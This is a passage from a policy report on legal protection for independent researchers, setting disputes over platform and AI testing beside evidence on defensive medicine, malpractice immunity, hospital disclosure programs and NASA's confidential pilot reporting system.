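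Republicans in the House of Representatives investigated and issued subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued in 2023 over the Virality Project, a related project on claims about COVID-19. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford Marks a Dangerous* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a *Washington Post* report of two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries by June 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), legal fees across Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions came to millions of dollars, and researchers also lost a great deal of time. The researchers faced online harassment too, which a legal defense does little to stop.

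Stanford, with an endowment of more than $35 billion, could afford lawyers, but the Observatory depended on grants and was struggling to raise money. Its founding director left in November 2023. The following June, its research director left after Stanford did not renew her contract, and others on the eight-person team were told to look for jobs elsewhere, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. The Election Integrity Partnership announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones. Other parts of the Observatory's program continued, including work on child safety.

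People disagree about the cause. Representative Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, responded to the news with "Free speech wins again!" In *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, Jackson (2024) read this as taking credit. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the group because of outside pressure. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory statement, the founding grants would soon run out and the group was looking for new support. Both accounts could be partly true. Funders may well avoid a group that attracts subpoenas, and a university can give in to pressure by letting contracts lapse without announcing why.

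Researchers at the University of Washington faced many of the same attacks as those at Stanford, but its Center for an Informed Public still studied rumors during the 2024 election under its own name. The two universities differed in funding, staff and leadership, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it shows that the attacks did not make it impossible to continue. Researchers on short contracts at Stanford mainly needed to know whether their jobs would last, and a well-funded legal defense did not guarantee that.

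### Who else can pay for a defense

Universities commonly defend and indemnify employees for work done within the scope of their jobs. California law generally requires public employers to defend an employee who asks, though they may refuse if the employee acted outside the job or if defending the person would create a conflict of interest. Private employers there must reimburse losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their work. A doctoral student may not count as an employee for all of their research, and someone who studies a platform as a side project may not be covered at all. An indemnity also covers only claims over past work, so it does not oblige the university to extend anyone's contract.

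Outside lawyers can fill part of the gap, as the Knight Institute did for Edelson and McCoy. University law clinics, where students work under supervision, also take cases for free. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) wrote an amicus brief, which an outsider submits to inform the court, and Breyer cited it several times in the CCDH ruling. CCDH still had to pay for hundreds of hours of its own work. Clinics and legal nonprofits have few lawyers and tend to choose cases that might set a precedent, so a researcher with a routine but expensive contract dispute may find nobody to take the case.

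Legal defense funds have a similar problem. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which security companies helped launch in 2023, pays for legal representation in disputes over good-faith security research. It chooses which cases to support, so a researcher cannot know before a test whether the fund will help. A study of political bias in a chatbot would probably fall outside its purpose.

Insurance is more predictable because the insurer has agreed in advance to pay. Media liability policies can cover claims such as defamation. But an insurer can raise the price, exclude a dispute that has already begun, or refuse coverage, and small groups that criticize large companies are unattractive customers.

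### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. It sent the subpoenas in a lawsuit Musk had brought over its plan to restructure from a company under nonprofit control into a more conventional business. One went to Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on a California AI safety law. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home and that it demanded private messages about the law. Another went to the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring.

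OpenAI's stated reason was that Musk might be funding or coordinating its critics. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said Encode's brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit raised legitimate questions about who was behind the group. Both Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. A party to a lawsuit may legitimately ask an outsider for relevant evidence, and Encode had chosen to enter the case. OpenAI's explanation is weaker for requests to groups that had not entered the case, and for requests for messages about a state law that was not at issue in the lawsuit.

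Neither group was accused of breaking any law, and that limited its defenses. CCDH could use the anti-SLAPP statute because X had made claims against it. An outsider who receives a subpoena in a federal case has no claims to get dismissed and must object on other grounds, such as irrelevance or excessive burden. Encode, which had a lawyer on its staff, refused to hand over documents and said it heard nothing more. The Midas Project had not been sued, but Johnston reported that insurers refused to cover it because of the subpoena.

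### Protecting the method or vetting the researcher

These arrangements help people after they have been threatened, while a statute could make some threats hopeless from the start. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add an exception to its terms for public-interest research. Facebook considered this for months and declined, saying it could not tell good-faith uses from bad ones. In 2022 Abdo and colleagues published a draft law that would take that decision away from the platforms.

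Their safe harbor would bar both civil claims and criminal liability for collecting information from a platform, as long as the project met several conditions:

- It uses automated collection, data that users donate, or research accounts set up to see how the platform treats different kinds of people.
- It collects public information, information about ads, or other categories that the FTC has approved.
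- Its purpose is to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and nobody uses the data for anything else or gives it to a government.
- The researchers take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and to avoid misleading them, and do not materially burden the platform's operation.

Anyone could qualify, with or without a university post. Abdo and colleagues favor protecting projects instead of credentialed people because much useful work comes from people without credentials and nobody has a good definition of a journalist. They add that letting a government or platform decide who qualifies would undermine the protection, and that a narrow definition might violate the First Amendment.

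Facebook's objection has some merit, since people who harvest personal data can also call themselves researchers. Abdo and colleagues accept that platforms have good reasons to ban scraping in general. They answer that US law already separates acceptable from unacceptable uses of medical records, which are at least as sensitive. Under their draft, a court would decide whether a project qualified, not the platform. But the researcher would have to prove that it did, so a platform could still force a nonprofit to spend a lot of money showing that it had followed the rules.

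The draft would cover only some of the researchers' conduct in the earlier disputes. It plainly covers Ad Observer's method and probably covers CCDH's scraping, but it does not list borrowed logins among the protected methods. It also would not have saved Edelson's and McCoy's accounts, because it protects against legal action but leaves platforms free to put up technical barriers. Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal for AI models adds a technical safe harbor to a legal one they described as similar to Knight's.

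Three senators put the Knight text almost word for word into a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. A later version, S. 1876, kept a section on a research safe harbor, but the U.S. Congress had not passed the bill when its term ended in January 2025.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data, including non-public data, from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An applicant must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. A national regulator checks that these conditions are met and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes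 to the request if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

Detailed rules for this procedure took effect on October 29, 2025, so 2026 is the first full year researchers could use it. Researchers apply through an online portal, and many applications go to Ireland's regulator because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. The process for public data is shorter. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and those at nonprofits qualify without a university affiliation.

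On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three violations concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data independently, including by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had previously sued a nonprofit in California for breaking a similar term. X has challenged the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court. In October 2025, the Commission had also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

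Unlike the Knight draft, Article 40 therefore requires the platform to give data to researchers who qualify, even if it dislikes the research. Applicants also learn whether a project is acceptable before they start, rather than in a lawsuit. The drawbacks are delay, paperwork and the exclusion of many independent researchers from non-public data. The right also covers only data about risks in the EU, and it does not protect anyone from lawsuits or governments elsewhere.

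Later in December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH and a US permanent resident. Ahmed sued to prevent his deportation, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. Common Dreams reported that he cited CCDH's dealings with Musk in his complaint.

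## Medicine: how doctors behave when they cannot be sued

Nobody has measured the effect of a safe harbor alone on security or social media researchers. Economists have come closer in medicine, because US military hospitals treated both patients who could sue for malpractice (harm from negligent care) and patients who could not.

### Extra tests and avoided patients

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to reduce the risk of a malpractice claim. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* describes two patterns. Assurance means investigating low-risk patients more than they need, such as ordering a scan for an ordinary headache. Avoidance means staying away from high-risk patients or procedures.

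An AI researcher who drops a sensitive test is practicing avoidance. One who runs the test but adds rounds of legal review that don't improve it comes closest to practicing assurance. Avoidance is much harder to study. An unnecessary scan appears on a bill, but there may be no record of a patient whom a surgeon quietly turned away, or of an AI study that nobody started. Most of the good measurements in medicine are therefore of assurance.

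Most doctors in these surveys said they practiced defensive medicine, but the surveys don't measure how much of their work is defensive. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* cites a survey in which 93 percent of doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania said they practiced it. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of neurosurgeons, 72 percent said they ordered imaging solely to protect themselves. One of the more detailed estimates, cited in the review *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions*, puts the cost of defensive medicine at $55 billion in 2008, or 2.8 percent of US health spending.

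Providing extra care may protect doctors from claims. The same review describes a study of hospital doctors in which those whose hospitalizations cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3 percent chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5 percent for those averaging $19,725. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the patients they saw. Avoiding an operation or an AI test is a surer defense, because nobody can sue over one that did not take place.

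### Military patients who could not sue

The US Military Health System insures service members, their families and retirees. From 2003 to 2013, the period Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied, a patient's right to sue depended on who the patient was and where they were treated.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
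| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) estimated the effect of immunity by taking the difference between military and civilian hospitals for active-duty patients and subtracting the same difference for everyone else. Either comparison alone would be misleading, because service members tend to be healthier than their families and military hospitals differ from civilian ones. To use invented numbers, if care at a military hospital cost 8 percent less than civilian care for service members but only 3 percent less for their families, the estimated effect of immunity would be the remaining 5 points.

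Patients, however, have some choice about where to go. If service members with complicated illnesses preferred civilian hospitals, their care there would cost more for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber therefore also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved patients for reasons unrelated to their health. Their online appendix lists 15 hospitals that closed their inpatient wards, merged or became clinics during the period. A closure made people who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital 23 percent less likely to receive inpatient treatment at any military hospital. After a closure, active-duty patients in the area received about 3 to 4 percent more intensive treatment relative to other patients. The increase appeared in the first year, at the same time as the move to civilian hospitals.

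Immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5 percent, and the effect was larger for diagnosis. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue received 22 percent less diagnostic testing. Doctors have a lot of discretion in diagnosis, and a missed illness can later look like negligence.

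Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients when they examined deaths within 90 days and within a year, unplanned readmissions within 30 days, and patient safety incidents. Fewer than one patient in 100 died within a year, so the study provides little evidence of how immunity would affect older or sicker people. Military doctors are also more likely than others to be on salary. A doctor who earns a fee for each test has a financial reason to order it, besides the fear of being sued, and immunity would not remove that reason.

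The 5 percent figure is imprecise. The published article calls the evidence "suggestive", and the alternative samples and methods in the appendix give reductions in treatment intensity from under 2 percent to about 13 percent. The figure is also a net effect, so if immunity made some doctors more willing to attempt risky procedures, the added spending would have offset part of the fall in protective testing. The study therefore gives good evidence that legal immunity changes what professionals do, but it does not separately estimate avoidance, the behavior that matters most for AI testing.

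### Limits on damages

States can also lower liability without abolishing it, most often by capping the damages a court may award. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used data on all elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced the legal pressure on doctors lowered spending by 5 to 9 percent, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. According to NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, the intensive treatment doctors gave because of liability pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

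Later studies mostly found smaller savings. *Fear of lawsuits linked to MDs' decisions* notes that comparisons of states with and without caps showed only small effects on total medical spending. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* describes conflicting results, with some studies finding differences in the use of X-rays and similar tests and others finding no difference in Medicare costs. The savings in the 1996 study may have been unusually large because its heart patients were old and seriously ill, and doctors could treat them in very expensive ways.

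A cap also differs from immunity because it limits only what the patient can win, which an insurer normally pays anyway. The doctor may still have to spend years answering an accusation of incompetence, whereas military-style immunity removes the lawsuit altogether. In the decision model, a cap reduces a loss that usually falls on the insurer and barely affects the probability of a suit. This is only a plausible reading, but it fits research on the frequency of claims. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that, in emergency visits from 2008 to 2017, hospitals admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. Other differences between states could explain some of that association.

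For AI researchers, a limit on the damages a developer could recover in court would resemble a cap. A developer's promise not to sue is closer to immunity, at least against that developer.

### Fear and actual risk

*Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues, 2010) uses a nationally representative survey to compare doctors' concern about malpractice with more objective measures of risk in their states, such as insurance premiums and limits on lawsuits. Concern was high even where the measured risk was low, and it differed only modestly between states with and without common reforms. Carrier and colleagues suggest that malpractice is a "dread risk", a frightening event whose likelihood people tend to overestimate.

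*Tort reform doesn't alleviate doctors' fear*, a report on the survey, says that several reforms, including caps on total damages, were individually associated with significantly lower concern among doctors. But the overall pattern was mixed, and David Katz, one of the researchers, concluded that the reforms would do relatively little to reassure doctors.

*High Physician Concern About Malpractice Risk Predicts More Aggressive Diagnostic Testing* (Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues, 2013) linked doctors' answers to a 2008 survey with 2007 to 2009 insurance claims for their Medicare patients' visits for new complaints of chest pain, headache and lower back pain. The doctors most worried about being sued were also the most likely to investigate aggressively. For headache, the rates of advanced imaging were 11.5 percent among doctors with high concern, 8.5 percent with medium concern and 6.4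 percent with low concern. When the researchers used indicators of legal risk in the state instead of each doctor's own level of concern, there was no longer a consistent relationship.

Temperament could explain part of this. A cautious doctor may both worry more about lawsuits and order more scans, and would still order them if lawsuits ended. The military study is better evidence that legal exposure causes extra testing. Together, the two studies suggest that the threat of lawsuits affects what doctors do, but doctors do not adjust their behavior closely to moderate changes in that threat.

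Doctors outside the United States also fear malpractice suits more often than they face them. In 2026, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* reported on 128 emergency doctors in Türkiye. Only 16.4 percent had been personally involved in a malpractice suit, but 84.4 percent felt at least some fear of one, and 78.1 percent knew a colleague who had faced one. Colleagues' experiences could explain why the fear is so widespread when few of the doctors had been involved in a suit themselves.

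Cover may do little to reassure people who do not understand it. Over half of the Romanian dentists in *Defensive Medical Practice in Dentistry*, another survey from 2026, feared malpractice claims, although few had direct experience of the law. Many saw their compulsory insurance as a formality needed for a license, and they distrusted it partly because they knew little about its exclusions. A university's indemnity policy could likewise fail to reassure researchers who have never read it.

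A protection can therefore lower the true risk and still change behavior very little. Active-duty immunity was easy to apply because a military doctor needed to know only the patient's status to be sure that no suit could follow. Researchers don't have that certainty when a company keeps the right to decide afterwards whether they acted in good faith.

### What happens when the standard changes

A court in a malpractice case asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, usually defined by what other doctors customarily do. Many US states once compared doctors only with others in their area. Over time these states adopted a national standard, so courts compared a rural doctor with doctors across the country.

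In a 2013 *American Economic Review* article, Frakes estimated that this change narrowed the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures by 30 to 50 percent. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) examined broad surgery rates by county. Local rates moved toward the national rate after a state adopted the national rule, so counties with low rates would tend to do more operations and those with high rates would tend to do fewer. The effect was stronger in rural counties.

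Some of that movement could come from a change in who practices where. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* considers whether doctors go to regions where the law favors the style of medicine they learned. This hardly weakens the result for anyone writing a standard, because a rule that attracts some practitioners and discourages others still changes what gets done.

The change of standard altered what conduct a doctor could defend in court, but it did not set a new limit on awards. Frakes and Jena think this helps explain why damage caps seem to matter so little. As long as courts judge doctors by their profession's own customs, a smaller penalty gives doctors little reason to depart from those customs, whereas replacing custom with a different standard gives them a direct reason to change.

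A safe harbor tied to a written standard would probably affect AI testing in the same way. If the standard lists approved methods, researchers will use those more and others less, even when the others would have found something important. If it requires testers to stop at the first harmful output, they won't learn whether the model would have supplied the dangerous details two prompts later. The conditions therefore deserve as much attention as the protection itself.

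A standard based on custom is also weak because defensive habits can become the custom, as the neurosurgeons' survey describes. Once most surgeons order a scan for back pain, a surgeon who relies on a physical examination appears to have skipped a step. HackerOne's principles refer disputes about good faith to best practices and standards. If cautious lawyers shape those practices, a more thorough tester could look reckless.

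### Apologies and admitted errors

Safe harbors are also supposed to make people more willing to report problems. In medicine the problem is often the doctor's own mistake, and fear of lawsuits is the usual explanation for silence. *Liability and the Health Care Bill*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, disputes that explanation. It cites comparisons with countries that have far less litigation, where doctors disclosed errors no more often, and quotes academics who knew of no statistical study linking malpractice exposure to less reporting. Shame and loyalty to colleagues can also keep doctors silent, and ending lawsuits would not remove either.

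*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (Viscusi, McMichael and Van Horn, 2019) counts 39 states, plus the District of Columbia, that passed apology laws. These laws give doctors a narrow protection: a patient cannot use a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators assumed that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue and more willing to settle.

The researchers tested this using all malpractice claims against 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. An earlier version of the paper (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi 2017) describes the dataset. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, apology laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment to resolve a claim. Surgeons saw no substantial change. McMichael and colleagues concluded that, on balance, apology laws increase liability risk.

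Their explanation is that doctors know things that patients do not. A patient whose illness got worse may not suspect a mistake until the doctor apologizes for one. The law keeps the apology out of the trial, but the patient now knows to ask for the records and call a lawyer. Surgical patients are more likely to know already that something went wrong, which may be why surgeons' risk did not rise. The result comes from one specialty and covers lawsuits and payments, not how often doctors apologized, so the laws may have increased both honesty and lawsuits.

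An AI tester could face a similar problem, because reporting a jailbreak to a developer also reveals a breach of the terms of service. A promise not to use the report as evidence would give the tester little protection, since the developer could find the same prompts in its own account logs. To be useful, the promise has to cover the testing as well as the report.

Some hospitals went much further than an apology law. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when its own investigation found an error. When it found none, it explained its reasons and defended any claim vigorously. It usually settled in its own name, so individual staff rarely appeared in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments. The hospital therefore bore much of the penalty that a doctor might otherwise fear.

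*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

| Michigan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Of these, lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
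| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The "after" period starts in February 2003 for the monthly rates, when the program was fully running, and in 2001 for the other figures, when it began. Claims that never became lawsuits did not fall significantly, so the program may have worked mainly by settling disputes before patients went to court. But the study compares one institution with its own past, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The hospital also employed its doctors and owned its insurer, which made it easier to decide on an offer and pay for it.

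Six Massachusetts hospitals adopted a similar program, and *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed its cases from 2013 to 2015. Care had met the proper standard in about three-quarters of the 989 events, so staff were mostly explaining bad outcomes that were nobody's fault. Of all the events, 91 percent did not meet the conditions for compensation, and only 5 percent led to claims or lawsuits. The median payment was $75,000. *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology does not lead to* (Duff-Brown, 2017) reports a national median of about $225,000 for malpractice suits that patients won, though those suits probably involved worse injuries.

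That study had no comparison group, and several of its funders were insurers. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) provides a stronger test. It compared trends at four of the Massachusetts hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no program. New claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and none got worse. The statewide decline probably contributed to the large drop in Michigan, but there is little evidence that honesty leads to many more lawsuits.

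Hospitals elsewhere announced communication-and-resolution programs and then hardly used them. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*, report that five New York City hospitals offered compensation in only one in six qualifying cases. Six facilities in Washington State put just 30 events through their program in 20 months. In both places, the institutions responsible for paying compensation also decided whether they owed it.

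The Massachusetts hospitals and their insurers made that decision too, but they applied written criteria for how serious the harm was, whether the treatment caused it and whether care fell below the standard. One participant said that a formal procedure meant a decision no longer rested on somebody's say-so. Full-time project managers pressed staff to follow it. The hospitals also promoted the program to doctors through department visits, posters and cards attached to staff badges, which one participant compared to a political campaign. Most of this account comes from the staff who ran these programs, who may have portrayed their own work too favorably, and the researchers had ties to the coalition behind the program.

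### What carries over to AI testing

The medical studies support broad, simple immunity over a smaller penalty, and they give a reason to keep publicizing a protection after adopting it. But we can't use the 22 percent fall in hospital tests to predict how much red teaming would increase. Frakes and Gruber measured how much unnecessary work disappeared when doctors felt safe, while a safe harbor for researchers is meant to produce useful work that isn't being done.

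A developer also has much more power over a tester than a patient has over a doctor, because it can close the tester's account, whereas a patient can sue a doctor but cannot bar them from the hospital. On the other hand, doctors nearly always have insurance and still feared lawsuits. An independent researcher may have no insurance, so an offer to pay legal costs could matter more in AI than the medical evidence suggests.

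The disclosure programs are a better model for AI companies' own employees than for outsiders. Michigan's doctors reported errors inside an institution that had agreed to take responsibility for them. Pilots get similar but weaker protection from regulators, who grant them limited immunity for reporting their own mistakes. An outside tester reports a company's mistakes, which the company may prefer not to hear about.

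Immunity in medicine also has a drawback that an AI company's promise not to sue testers can avoid. Service members injured by a military doctor's negligence lost the right to sue. A company that makes this promise gives up only its own claims, so other people harmed by a careless tester can still sue.

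## Aviation: limited immunity for pilots who report mistakes

Pilots in the United States can avoid penalties for some mistakes by reporting them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential program that NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes violations, helps pay for the program but does not learn who filed a report unless the report describes a crime or an accident.

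### How a report works

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends below the assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt, but a controller notices. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular now in force, gives the pilot ten days to send NASA a written report, counted from the violation or from when the pilot learned, or should have learned, of it. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else who sees a hazard can also file.

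NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA receives both kinds, with the reporter's name still attached. Other reports stay at NASA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each one within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything that could identify other people in the report, and NASA eventually destroys the original.

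The FAA may meanwhile open a case based on what the controller saw. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the competence to hold a license.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
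- The pilot can prove, normally with the returned strip, that the report went to NASA within the ten days.

A pilot may file any number of reports, but once the FAA has recorded a violation, the pilot cannot get a waiver for another violation committed in the next five years.

William Reynard, who directed the program for NASA, distinguished two kinds of protection. Use immunity means the FAA cannot use the report itself against anyone. Section 91.25 of the FAA's regulations makes this binding, except for crimes and accidents. Transactional immunity waives the penalty, even when the FAA learned of the violation from someone else. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but called use immunity essential.

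Apology laws in medicine offer a much weaker form of use immunity, because the patient has already heard the apology, whereas the FAA never receives the pilot's report. But both of the pilot's protections bind only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline the pilot and an injured passenger can still sue.

### Why NASA receives the reports

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) notes that no system existed for passing such warnings to other airlines.

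The FAA started a reporting program in the spring of 1975 and offered a limited waiver of penalties, but few people used it. Pilots and controllers distrusted the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. They were also reluctant to describe their errors to an authority that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement powers, to take over the reports. It also won the support of pilots' and controllers' organizations, after agreeing to keep the names of airlines and the models of aircraft out of the database.

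*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony to Congress that the number of reports then rose about tenfold. Both programs waived penalties, so the change of recipient from the FAA to NASA probably explains much of the increase. Endorsements must have helped too, since unions that had opposed the FAA's program recommended NASA's to their members. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a former director of the program who thought it important that the rules name NASA, because a promise to use "some third party" would have left pilots wondering who it was.

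The history suggests that people report their own errors more readily to an organization that cannot punish them. Most AI testers who find a flaw report it to the developer, which can close their accounts, much as pilots in 1975 reported to the FAA, which could penalize them.

NASA also gave people a reason to keep reporting. According to Reynard, it returned each reporter's stamped strip, sometimes with a personal note from the analyst, along with a thank-you letter, blank forms and the latest safety newsletter. He believed most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. The federal agencies that joined CISA's disclosure platform similarly received reports once researchers could expect somebody to read them.

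### Two changes in the immunity

The FAA has twice reduced the protection it offered, and the results were very different.

From 1968 to 1971, the FAA gave immunity to people who reported near collisions. *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, an FAA circular issued in 1972, announced that this policy had ended on December 31, 1971. The FAA still encouraged reports and said it would respond with corrective action rather than discipline. According to McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, reports had averaged 1,620 a year under the immunity policy. In 1972 there were 231, a fall of 86 percent.

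This is some of the clearest evidence in any field that immunity changes how much people report. A friendly statement of intent from the FAA was evidently not an effective substitute. But the FAA also abolished its special reporting form at the same time and told pilots to report by radio or telephone, or to contact a local office. Some of the fall in reports may come from that change, or from changes in how the agency counted them.

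The FAA reduced immunity a second time in 1979. Its administrator, Langhorne Bond, had proposed to end the waiver entirely for people who reported to NASA, while keeping their reports confidential. Pilots' groups and members of Congress objected, and the two sides compromised. One timely report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, but from July 1979 it protected only the person who filed it, and only if they had no recent violations and could prove they had filed it.

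The number of reports did not collapse this time. NASA had received about 16,000 by March 1979, in just under three years. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, put the total at more than 25,000 after a little over four years, so the monthly rate had held steady or risen slightly. But as Eisenbraun foresaw, when a report protects only its author, two pilots in the same cockpit each have a reason to file, so the total could hold up while the number of incidents reported fell. Still, people kept filing reports under a narrower waiver when they trusted the recipient.

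### What the number of reports can show

The figures below come mainly from NASA, including its newsletter *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996). The 2025 figure is from the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) by ACSF, a safety group for charter operators.

| Period | Reports to NASA per month |
|---|---|
| First months, 1976 | About 400 |
| March 1996 | 2,568 |
| 2014 | About 7,500 |
| 2019 | About 9,000 |
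| 2020 | About 5,500 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| First half of 2025 | About 11,000 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026. People clearly find the system worth using, but the growth in reports does not measure the effect of immunity, because the immunity rules have changed little since 1979. The growth may partly reflect online reporting, which is easier than mailing a form, and the copies some airlines now send NASA of reports from their own programs. Reports fell in 2020, when far fewer planes flew because of the pandemic.

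The counts also do not show how often something goes wrong. NASA warns that the several thousand altitude errors reported to it each year could be more than half of all such errors or a small fraction. People who know about the program report more, so a hazard can look worse where awareness is high. NASA does not check whether the reports are true. When reports to ACSF's own program dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, the group could not tell how much of the drop came from safer flying and how much from people reporting less.

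An agency with a stake in the numbers may also misread them. After the government fired most air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA cited a decline in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group then obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA raised its 1984 count from 299 to 589 and acknowledged that near collisions had been increasing since the strike.

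Self-selected reports are much better for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are. In the late 1970s a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot reported this to NASA, which already had a similar report from another pilot. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Two reports were enough to prompt the change, whether or not they were typical. The same applies to reports of flaws in AI models. A developer can learn what to fix from a single jailbreak report, but can learn little about how often users succeed, even from a thousand reports.

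It is harder to show that the program has prevented crashes. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that it had, but conceded that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

### Does immunity shelter careless pilots?

Bond's case for ending the waiver rested on this fear. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to drop 116 others because of the immunity. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

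Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, examined the agency's figures. About 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline then in force for asking NASA whether a report existed. In another 40 percent, Burton found shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for 175. Of those, 21 concerned deliberate acts or other violations that the waiver did not cover, so the FAA could still have pursued them.

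The present rules protect ordinary carelessness, at least until the FAA records a violation, because a careless mistake is usually inadvertent. The FAA accepts this in return for information. Without the promise of confidentiality, a pilot whose error nobody else saw would probably have told no one, so the FAA loses few cases it could otherwise have brought. It does lose some deterrence when other people saw the error. The airline with the blank forms may have been exploiting the rules, but it was also sending NASA the kind of reports the program was set up to collect.

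Air traffic controllers now have a separate program, ATSAP, with its own protections. According to Rosenkrans (2012), controllers filed far more reports through it than they had before. The increase did not show whether the FAA was managing the program well, and that July the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) called for better oversight, accountability and transparency.

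### When airlines and pilots disagreed over discipline

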